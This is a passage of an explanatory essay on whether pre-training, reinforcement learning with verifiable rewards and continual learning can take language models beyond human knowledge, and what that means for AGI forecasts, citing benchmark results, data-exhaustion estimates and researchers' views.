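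Patel largely accepts that forecast. He borrows a comparison between pre-training data and fossil fuels, which will run out but were needed to get from water wheels to solar panels. He writes that a method that uses no human data may eventually do best, but the first very capable systems may still need human data.

### What happened in Go

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned without the human games that AlphaGo had started from. It was given only the rules and began by playing at random. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

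Patel points out that AlphaGo was also superhuman, so starting from human games had not limited it to human level. He concludes that human data did no harm but stopped helping much at a large enough scale.

The 100–0 result doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, because DeepMind also changed the network and the way it searched for moves. DeepMind separately trained a copy of the new network only to predict human moves. This copy was stronger at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within a day. Because the copy never went on to play against itself, this comparison shows the limits of imitation alone. It doesn't test whether starting with imitation limits a program that later learns through self-play.

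Learning by trial and error is also easier to start in Go than in open-ended tasks. One side wins even when both play badly, so a program playing itself has successes to learn from in its first game. A program that writes random text will practically never produce a valid proof or a working web browser, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

Learning from scratch has also tended to produce systems that are good at only one task. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI, 2025) that DeepMind hoped its Atari-playing system would transfer skills between games, but training on one game usually made it worse at learning the next. He credits pre-training with the largest gain in generality in the history of AI. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that human data can become unnecessary in a game with exact rules,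 but weak evidence that a system could learn medicine or programming without it.

### How a verifiable reward works

Suppose a prompt asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. A program can multiply the numbers in the model's answer and give a reward of 1 if the product is 8,051 and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to write a solution for the model to imitate.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out the calculation for GRPO, a common training method. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and attempt i gets an "advantage" of

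Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the average reward for the group and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For eight attempts, the advantages are:

| Correct attempts | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
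| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 8 | None to reward | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | None to discourage |

If one attempt ends with 83 × 97, training strongly reinforces everything the model wrote in that attempt, including the reasoning. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, even if one attempt found 83 and got only the other number wrong.

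Pre-training largely determines how often this happens. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts gets at least one success in about 8% of groups of eight attempts. A model that solves it once in a million attempts would need about 125,000 such groups, on average, to get one success. A model with no pre-training that picked at random from 100,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts.

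Some methods let a model learn even when all its answers are wrong. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards), Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give wrong answers a reward of −1, so eight wrong answers still become less likely. But the model learns only which answers to avoid, and nearly all the alternatives are wrong too.

### New abilities or greater reliability?

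If RL can only reinforce what a model already does occasionally, it might make the model more reliable without helping it solve anything new. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt is right. A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt solves the problem within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose RL improves a model on one problem and makes it worse on another:

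| | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Average solved in 1 attempt | Average solved in 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before RL | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

The trained model is far better on the first attempt, but the original model solves more with 256 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with verifiable rewards did better than their base models when given one or a few attempts per problem, but worse when given tens or hundreds. This held for mathematics, programming and questions about images. With 128 attempts per problem on one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version.

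Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school problems the models solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They concluded that the training they studied did not produce new kinds of reasoning. Imitating a stronger model's solutions did produce new kinds, and they suggested that longer training or interaction with an environment might too.

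Some of the newest results also suggest that learning by trial and error does not remove the limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, while the RL-trained version solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed to solve. The developers cancelled a longer training run because of this result, though they call the result decisive only for their own set-up.

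Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training. Its first-attempt accuracy on school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Probes of its internal activity detected planted reasoning errors about equally well throughout, which suggests that the model didn't get better at representing mistakes. But the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge, although by the measure Yue and colleagues use, a rise would count slightly in favour of new abilities.

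Chen and colleagues argue that a fall in the 256-attempt score can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem on one of eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate it is practically certain to succeed at least once in 256. More training on that problem can't raise the score, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. In their experiment, first-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, while the 256-attempt score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

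The researchers also tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of these early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the model's 256-attempt score on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's.

But failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. At a success rate of 0.1%, a model has a 77% chance of failing all 256 times, so some solutions that seem new may be ones the model could already find but didn't in the first test.

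A larger jump is harder to explain this way. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of puzzles that its starting model could not solve. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test that a solution passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model fully solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then it suddenly found the key strategy. By the end, the share of puzzles it solved within a fixed number of attempts was nearly 100 percentage points higher than the starting model's. This is probably the best evidence here that RL can add an ability, though the starting model had already had some post-training.

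Cai and colleagues combined RL with training on a teacher's solutions. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what a model could solve, trained it on written solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued with RL. The 256-attempt score rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. This suggests that a few examples can help a model solve problems it previously failed on every attempt, but it isn't evidence that RL alone can do so, because the model also imitated the teacher's solutions.

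RL may also do more when the task involves several actions. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained models to answer questions by searching a small library. Finding the nationality of a film's director, for example, takes one search for the director and another for the nationality. With 64 attempts and up to five searches in each, these were the numbers solved out of 100 questions:

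| Type of question | Original model | After imitating expert searches | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, without searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the questions with dependent searches, the RL model solved five that the original model missed and missed one that the original solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. The evidence that RL did better than imitation is stronger. Both models had trained on the same problems, but the RL model solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model missed, and missed only one that the imitation-trained model solved. Zhai and colleagues think RL mainly taught the model to use what it found, rather than to search for different things.

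New combinations of familiar steps seem easier to learn than new strategies. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and problems that required unfamiliar arrangements of the arithmetic. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL greatly improved single mathematical skills but often didn't help with problems that combined them. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy.

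Evidence from the models' internals is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features related to reasoning that had no measurable effect early in RL but had one by the end, and treats them as abilities that RL built from scratch. But a new feature could instead be a more efficient way of doing something the model could already do.

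*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), an overview of the field, attributes many of the conflicting findings to differences in how well the original model suited the task. It also cites a theoretical limit that standard RL can't produce an answer if the original model gave it a probability of exactly zero. This limit rules out very few answers, because language models give every token some probability. The practical limit is how many attempts developers can run to get a first success.

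Even if RL only made models more reliable, that would be valuable, because it could bring out knowledge that a base model has but rarely expresses. Someone who can't recognise the right answer gets little use from a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts, but can often use one that is right 90% of the time.

### Why checking helps

It is a little puzzling that a model can learn anything from judging its own attempts. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* examines a version of this puzzle in training on human preferences. Developers often train a reward model to predict which response people prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training data, and the language model's own responses add no more. So in theory, training the language model directly on the same data should work equally well.

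In one experiment, a small model learned to summarise posts better by trial and error than by direct training, with the same starting point and preference data for both methods. When the model was trained directly on the preference data, GPT-4o preferred its summaries to ones written by people 49.7% of the time. When the model instead learned from scores for its own new summaries, GPT-4o preferred them 56.1% of the time. A second round of direct training reached only 52.2%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gap.

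The explanation with the least evidence against it is that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. For example, confirming that 83 × 97 is 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding those factors takes a search. If the rule for recognising a good answer is simple, a learner needs less data to learn that rule than to learn to produce good answers directly. Reinforcement learning then searches for behaviour that satisfies the rule.

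An automatic check can also pick out a right answer that a base model gives only once in a million attempts. But the check can be no more accurate than the people or data used to create it.

### Following rewards or following the crowd

Rewards can also weaken models' habit of copying whatever is common. In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) gave models a written record of someone pressing ten coloured buttons, each with a different average reward. They repeated one press up to 100 times in the record, then asked the models to choose a button.

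A model with 2 billion parameters chose the button that appeared most often in its prompt 96% of the time, whatever reward that button gave, while a model with 27 billion did so only 14% of the time. The button was common in the prompt, not in the training corpus, so the result doesn't show that small models believe whatever most web pages say. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from pre-training or from the small model's limited ability.

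The larger model instead tended to settle on the best button it had already tried. After 50 presses, it had tried only about 65% of the ten buttons on average. When the researchers asked it to calculate which button a standard exploration method would choose, it was right 87% of the time, but it then usually pressed the button that had done best so far.

RL on the small model's own reasoning and choices reduced both problems. When the record contained no more than ten repetitions, the model chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, though it still copied more often when there were many repetitions. It also tried more of the buttons, and more still when it received an extra reward for pressing a new one. RL can therefore change a tendency left by pre-training, but developers may have to reward exploration explicitly.

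### Answers that nobody had written

Even if every answer in the corpus came from people, a system could still go beyond it by proposing something new and checking it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses pre-trained language models to suggest changes to a program, tests the changed versions automatically, and develops the best ones further. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Anyone can check the new method by working through the algebra.

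AlphaEvolve does its trial and error while searching, without changing the language model's parameters, but the check does the same job as in RL. Without it, the useful suggestion would have been lost among many bad ones. The result is therefore evidence against a knowledge ceiling for the combined system, but it doesn't show that a base model could have given the answer if asked.

In pure mathematics, a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language, even if nobody has proved the result before. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and search the literature for an earlier solution before calling the answer new.

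Sutton would probably accept such results without changing his mind, since he doesn't count mathematics as learning about the physical world. A proof checker can confirm a theorem about matrices without any observation, but a program can't determine how a new drug affects the liver unless somebody has measured it. A better test for him would be whether a system can design an experiment, get the measurements and change its theory when they contradict it.

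### Subjects without a reliable check

RL corrects a mistake only if the mistake lowers the model's reward. Training on mathematics never penalises a wrong date for a medieval battle. Zhai and colleagues found that training a model to search did not change the number of mathematics problems it could solve. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, RL on mathematics preserves or improves several other abilities better than imitation does. That is encouraging, but a model can keep or improve an ability without correcting its false beliefs.

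In history, politics and much of medicine, a model's answers can only be checked against a person's judgment, a reference work or another model's output, any of which may contain the same mistake. Even in mathematics, checking only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a valid argument.

People also choose the problems. Patel, summarising Sutton's side as strongly as he can, says current RL takes place in playgrounds that people set up to teach particular skills. A model trained this way learns only from the consequences that developers decided to include.

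### How much can a reward teach?

Ord estimates that RL gives a model far less information than pre-training does for the same amount of computation. Specifying one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. But a model that has learned a lot about language can predict much of the text, so for most of pre-training each token provides perhaps 3 new bits.

With a pass-or-fail reward, an entire attempt provides at most 1 bit of information, and only when the model has an even chance of success. At a success rate of 1%, the average is about 0.08 bits. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, as in the reasoning models of early 2025, reinforcement learning provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pre-training. If a task takes a million tokens, it provides about three million times less.

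The RL stage of the open model Instella-MoE used roughly 717,000 responses. If each was graded only pass or fail, the rewards carried at most about 90 kilobytes of information in total. The model's pre-training text carried roughly 2 terabytes, at about 2.5 bits per token.

Ord warns against reading too much into such figures. They are upper limits on what a model could learn, and much of the information in pre-training, such as the exact wording of a careless comment, is of little use. Information about whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful. Developers can also provide more information by giving partial credit, as *RL Grokking Recipe* did.

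The estimate fits the view that RL mostly selects among existing abilities. Picking the best of 1,000 strategies a model already has takes only about 10 bits of information, while learning thousands of unfamiliar facts takes far more. Ord suspects that RL will produce great depth in the areas developers train on but less breadth than pre-training did. This gives defenders of pre-training a reason to keep it, since a system that learned everything from occasional rewards would need an enormous number of attempts.

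### Can a model learn how to keep learning?

In March 2026 some sceptics argued that imitation can't teach a model to keep learning after release, when its parameters no longer change.

Suppose researchers record a program learning the video game Breakout, from its first random moves through a million changes to its parameters. They train a second network to predict the recording, then freeze that network's parameters. To continue the recording accurately, the frozen network would have to work out the effects of all those changes using only its temporary internal activity. The sceptics think the only practical way to do this is to run the learning program itself, at which point the system is no longer just imitating. They think training by reinforcement learning wouldn't solve this either, though they accept that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could succeed.

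The sceptics give the example of a model whose corpus contains no linear algebra. Someone puts a textbook on the subject in its prompt and asks it hard questions that the book doesn't answer. A student would spend weeks learning what a matrix is before moving on to later chapters. The model has to make sense of the whole chain of ideas in a fixed number of layers each time it writes a token, so the sceptics predict it would fail.

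Defenders reply that the model can write down what it works out in its last layers and then read these notes with its first layers, so a long series of notes allows many more steps of thought. RL could also teach it to write explanations that suit it and to notice when it hasn't understood something. The sceptics answer that notes are just more text, and that the textbook already contains good explanations. Neither side reports having run the experiment.

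Other defenders prefer modest additions, such as occasionally training the model on its own best reasoning. Another proposal uses a second network to turn a document directly into a small change in the model's parameters. Patel suggests letting a model call fine-tuning as a tool and using RL to reward it for teaching itself well. He says he doesn't know how well this would work, and researchers have told him that fine-tuning on everything a model observes works badly.

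The sceptics agree that a system which updates its own parameters would be a real continual learner. But some doubt that language models could develop new concepts and train on them without outside help. If the sceptics are right, reading and writing ever longer notes can't replace continual learning in a frozen model, but developers could still start with a pre-trained model and add another way of learning.

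Researchers could test the claim about imitation by training a network on recordings of another program's training that stop before that program reaches its best score. If the network kept improving past that point, it would have learned something about how to learn. In one experiment that defenders cited, a network seemed to improve faster than the program it imitated. But the network had probably also been trained on recordings from much later in that program's training, so it could have copied the better strategy from them.

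## What does the argument imply for AI forecasts?

Many AI forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. If language models are a dead end, AGI may take longer to arrive, but how much longer depends on the kind of dead end.

### What each kind of dead end predicts

If there is a knowledge ceiling, base models should level off as they approach what the people who wrote their training text collectively knew. But they could also level off because developers run out of new text or stop spending money on pre-training. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that base models are near a ceiling. You also think they have an 80% chance of leveling off by 2030 if they are near one, and a 40% chance if they aren't. If they level off by then, your estimate that they were near a ceiling should rise from 30%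 to about 46%. If they keep improving, it should fall to about 13%.

If the locked-in error argument is right, models will keep repeating popular misconceptions while they improve at other things. Testing this would require new questions, since the TruthfulQA questions have been public for years. Even a clear result should have little effect on most forecasts of AGI, because a system that repeats the myth about folding paper could still do an accountant's job. It would matter more for forecasts about medical research, where a mistake that everyone shares can waste years of work.

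If pre-training is the wrong foundation, systems built on it will eventually fall behind systems built in another way. This prediction has no date, and it doesn't rule out AGI soon, because researchers can switch to a different method. For example, a forecaster might give AGI by 2035 a 50% chance if pre-training is a good foundation and 15% if it is a bad one. Raising their probability that it is a bad one from 20% to 60% would lower their forecast for 2035 from 43% to 29%.

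### Forecasts of when the text will run out

Developers could also run out of text while more of it would still help. This is a different problem from a knowledge ceiling, where more text from the same people wouldn't help.

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the largest training datasets contained about 2 trillion words and were growing by more than 50% a year. They put the stock of high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers and filtered web pages, at about 9 trillion words, growing by 4% to 5% a year. They concluded that developers would probably use it all before 2026.

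Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised this in a new version of the paper. They now estimate the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens, mainly because they counted more web text as good enough and allowed for training on the same text several times. Epoch AI's summary of *Will we run out of data?* gives an 80% confidence interval of 2026 to 2032 for when developers will have used all of this text, and the paper's median is 2028. The date would be about a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on more text than is most efficient, which they often do because small models are cheaper to run.

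The 2022 forecast seems to have underestimated how much text was usable. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its largest model on 33 trillion tokens. That is probably around 25 trillion words, more than the 2022 paper's upper estimate of 17 trillion for all high-quality text, although the two figures may not cover the same kinds of text. The 2022 paper included the caveat that developers might learn to extract good data from poor sources.

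It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast. DeepSeek's corpus is about a ninth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens. It would reach that size in late 2031 if it grew by 50% a year, or in 2029 if it doubled every year. Other companies may already use more text without publishing the amount.

Developers can also get more out of the text they have by training on it more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work which found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, but that further repetition quickly becomes less useful. The figure of 300 trillion tokens already accounts for repetition, so a forecaster shouldn't add it again.

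Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for larger savings. They cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computation used in pre-training quadruples. The most efficient amount of text grows with the square root of the computation, so developers would ideally double their text every year.

Kim and colleagues trained models on the same 200 million tokens repeatedly. They penalised large parameters much more strongly than usual, so that the models would memorise less, and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimate that ordinary training would need about five times as much text to reach the same loss, even with unlimited computation. If this fivefold saving held for the largest models, it would make up for about two and a half years of the difference between 3% growth and doubling. But that is a big extrapolation, because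 DeepSeek's corpus is 165,000 times larger than theirs.

### Is training text like fossil fuel?

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known warning about text running out at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. The Decoder reported that he spoke of "peak data", said "we have but one internet" and compared training data to fossil fuels. He also said that pre-training "as we know it will unquestionably end", according to CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*.

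Unlike oil, text can be reused. As The Decoder points out, the comparison works better for the knowledge that models can extract from text, because copying a page adds nothing new to learn. Better training methods are like more efficient engines, which get more out of each barrel but don't produce any oil. Villalobos and colleagues thought that text written by models, other kinds of data and more efficient training would probably overcome the shortage of web text. But they also expected that AI would at some point have to learn from the real world to surpass human knowledge of it.

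Sutskever's prediction is hard to judge because it has no date and "as we know it" could mean several things. In November 2025, in Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he still called the data "very clearly finite". He also said that Google's Gemini team seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training. He doubted that 100 times more scale would transform everything, and said that, judging by posts on Twitter, companies now used more computation for RL than for pre-training.

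His main concern in the interview was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but will probably have a less successful career than a talented student who practises for 100 hours. If he is right, the shortage of text is partly a result of poor generalisation, since a learner that generalised better would need less text.

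### Are base models still improving?

Most published scores are for finished products, so they don't show whether pre-training itself is still producing better models. DeepSeek is an exception, because it tested several of its base models under the same conditions:

| Test | V3.2 base (671 billion parameters) | V4-Flash base (284 billion) | V4-Pro base (1.6 trillion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
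| Facts recalled without searching (FACTS Parametric) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| Programming (BigCodeBench) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 |

These base models have clearly not levelled off in factual knowledge. V4-Pro knows much more than V4-Flash, although DeepSeek trained them on 33 and 32 trillion tokens respectively. V4-Pro has over five times as many parameters, so a larger model can apparently still learn much more from about the same amount of text. That is encouraging for developers worried about running out of text.

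The scores for reasoning and programming are more mixed. The puzzle scores hardly changed, perhaps because the test is too easy to separate these models. Both V4 models did worse than V3.2 on one programming test, BigCodeBench, but better on the other, HumanEval. These results only weakly support the view that pre-training now adds facts but little reasoning ability.

But the results don't rule out a knowledge ceiling. People already know the answers to all these questions, and a model that gets 55% of them right still knows far less than the people who wrote its training text collectively know. A base model could double its score without learning anything people don't already know.

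In September 2026, DeepSeek reported that its new base model performs as well as V4-Pro while using far fewer parameters per token, and that it predicts unseen text better than either V4 model (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). DeepSeek attributes this partly to more careful data selection and a more varied corpus that includes more than text.

DeepSeek ran all these tests itself. It also added records of AI agents at work to the V4 corpus during mid-training, so the results are evidence about pre-training as developers now practise it, not about pre-training on web text alone. Outsiders can't easily make the same comparison for the leading American models, because the companies don't usually release the base versions.

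### What the overall trend can show

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores about 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores about 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 14 to 15 points a year into September 2026. Anyone who expected AI progress to slow down soon because of the warning about peak data has so far been wrong on this measure.

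But the leading systems were also trained with RL and could reason at length before answering, so their scores don't show how far pre-training alone would have gone. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. The best fit used separate trends for models that write out long reasoning and models that don't. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

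Several things changed in the same few months, including heavier use of RL and more computation per answer, and Epoch AI could not separate their effects. The three measures on which progress sped up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where automatic checks make RL easier. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, so it may be unlike the tasks developers train on. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

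Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* comes a little closer to separating the causes. It measures the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning, based on how long a person would take to do them. That length doubles about once a year, while an earlier study found that the length of software tasks models can do with written reasoning doubles every 182 days. Over two years, these rates give roughly a fourfold increase without written reasoning and a sixteenfold increase with it.

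Redwood Research concludes that most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning, which suggests that pre-training is not the main source of recent progress. But the models in the study had also been through post-training, which may account for some of the fourfold increase.

### What forecasters expect

One sceptic, writing in late 2025, puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. The sceptic argues that general intelligence requires fast learning and that scaling doesn't make AI learn faster. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years of the video game StarCraft II against itself to reach the level of top players. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of playing time, so by this count people learn the game over 2,500 times faster. For many skills, the data needed to learn this slowly doesn't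 exist. Psychotherapists, for instance, rarely record their sessions because they are private.

The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaStar, because the professional learned some useful skills outside the game, such as how to read a map. It also doesn't support the wrong-foundation view. StarCraft II was too complex for AlphaStar to learn by trial and error alone, so DeepMind first trained it to imitate the human players in 971,000 games.

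The sceptic also wrote that language models had never produced a correct and original idea in any field. AlphaEvolve's matrix method was already a counterexample, at least for a language model combined with an automatic check. Putting the probability of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000 requires near certainty that nobody will find a better way for AI to learn. A 5% chance of finding one by 2030 and a 5% chance of then turning it into AGI by the end of 2032 would alone give 2.5 in 1,000.

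Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He has long argued that text contains too little about the physical world, and that AI should learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen. This is the wrong-foundation view, which is compatible with an early or a late date for AGI, depending on how soon his alternative works.

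Patel is more optimistic about the long run. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expects AGI within "the next decade or two", and defines it as the ability to automate about 95% of knowledge work. He thinks AI companies will make early progress on continual learning in 2026 but could take another five to ten years to reach human level.

His main reason for caution is that companies pay to train models on particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that much of this training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do. He gives the example of a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of cell. Developers could train a model for that task, but another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a worker does a hundred such tasks a day.

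Patel also points out that pre-training has followed a clear trend over many orders of magnitude of computation, while nobody has published a comparable trend for RL. He cites an estimate by Ord that RL would need about a million times more computation to give an improvement similar to that between GPT generations. The rising capability index is consistent with Patel's view, because he expects models to become impressive quickly and useful more slowly.

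*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, forecasts much faster progress from the present approach. In the scenario, companies update their models more and more often, until AI systems speed up research enough to find a more human-like way of learning during 2027. A reader who defended this view in a comment on Patel's essay expects it to take somewhat longer. But the reader argues that if AI can do nearly all the programming and help interpret experiments, 5 to 15 years of remaining research could take only 1 to 3.

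The same reader thinks slow learning may matter less when many copies of a model work together. Even if a model needed 1,000 times more data than a person to learn a job, tens of thousands of copies could collect that data quickly, and developers could train the next version on all of it. This would work for accounting but not for winning a war, because the copies can't gather experience from 1,000 different wars.

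Patel finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn will solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. The reader answers that these systems only have to make human researchers faster. Finishing in 1 to 3 years instead of 5 to 15 means working five times as fast, and AI would have to speed up at least four fifths of the work to achieve that. If researchers spend half their time waiting for large experiments to finish, even instant programming would at most double their speed.
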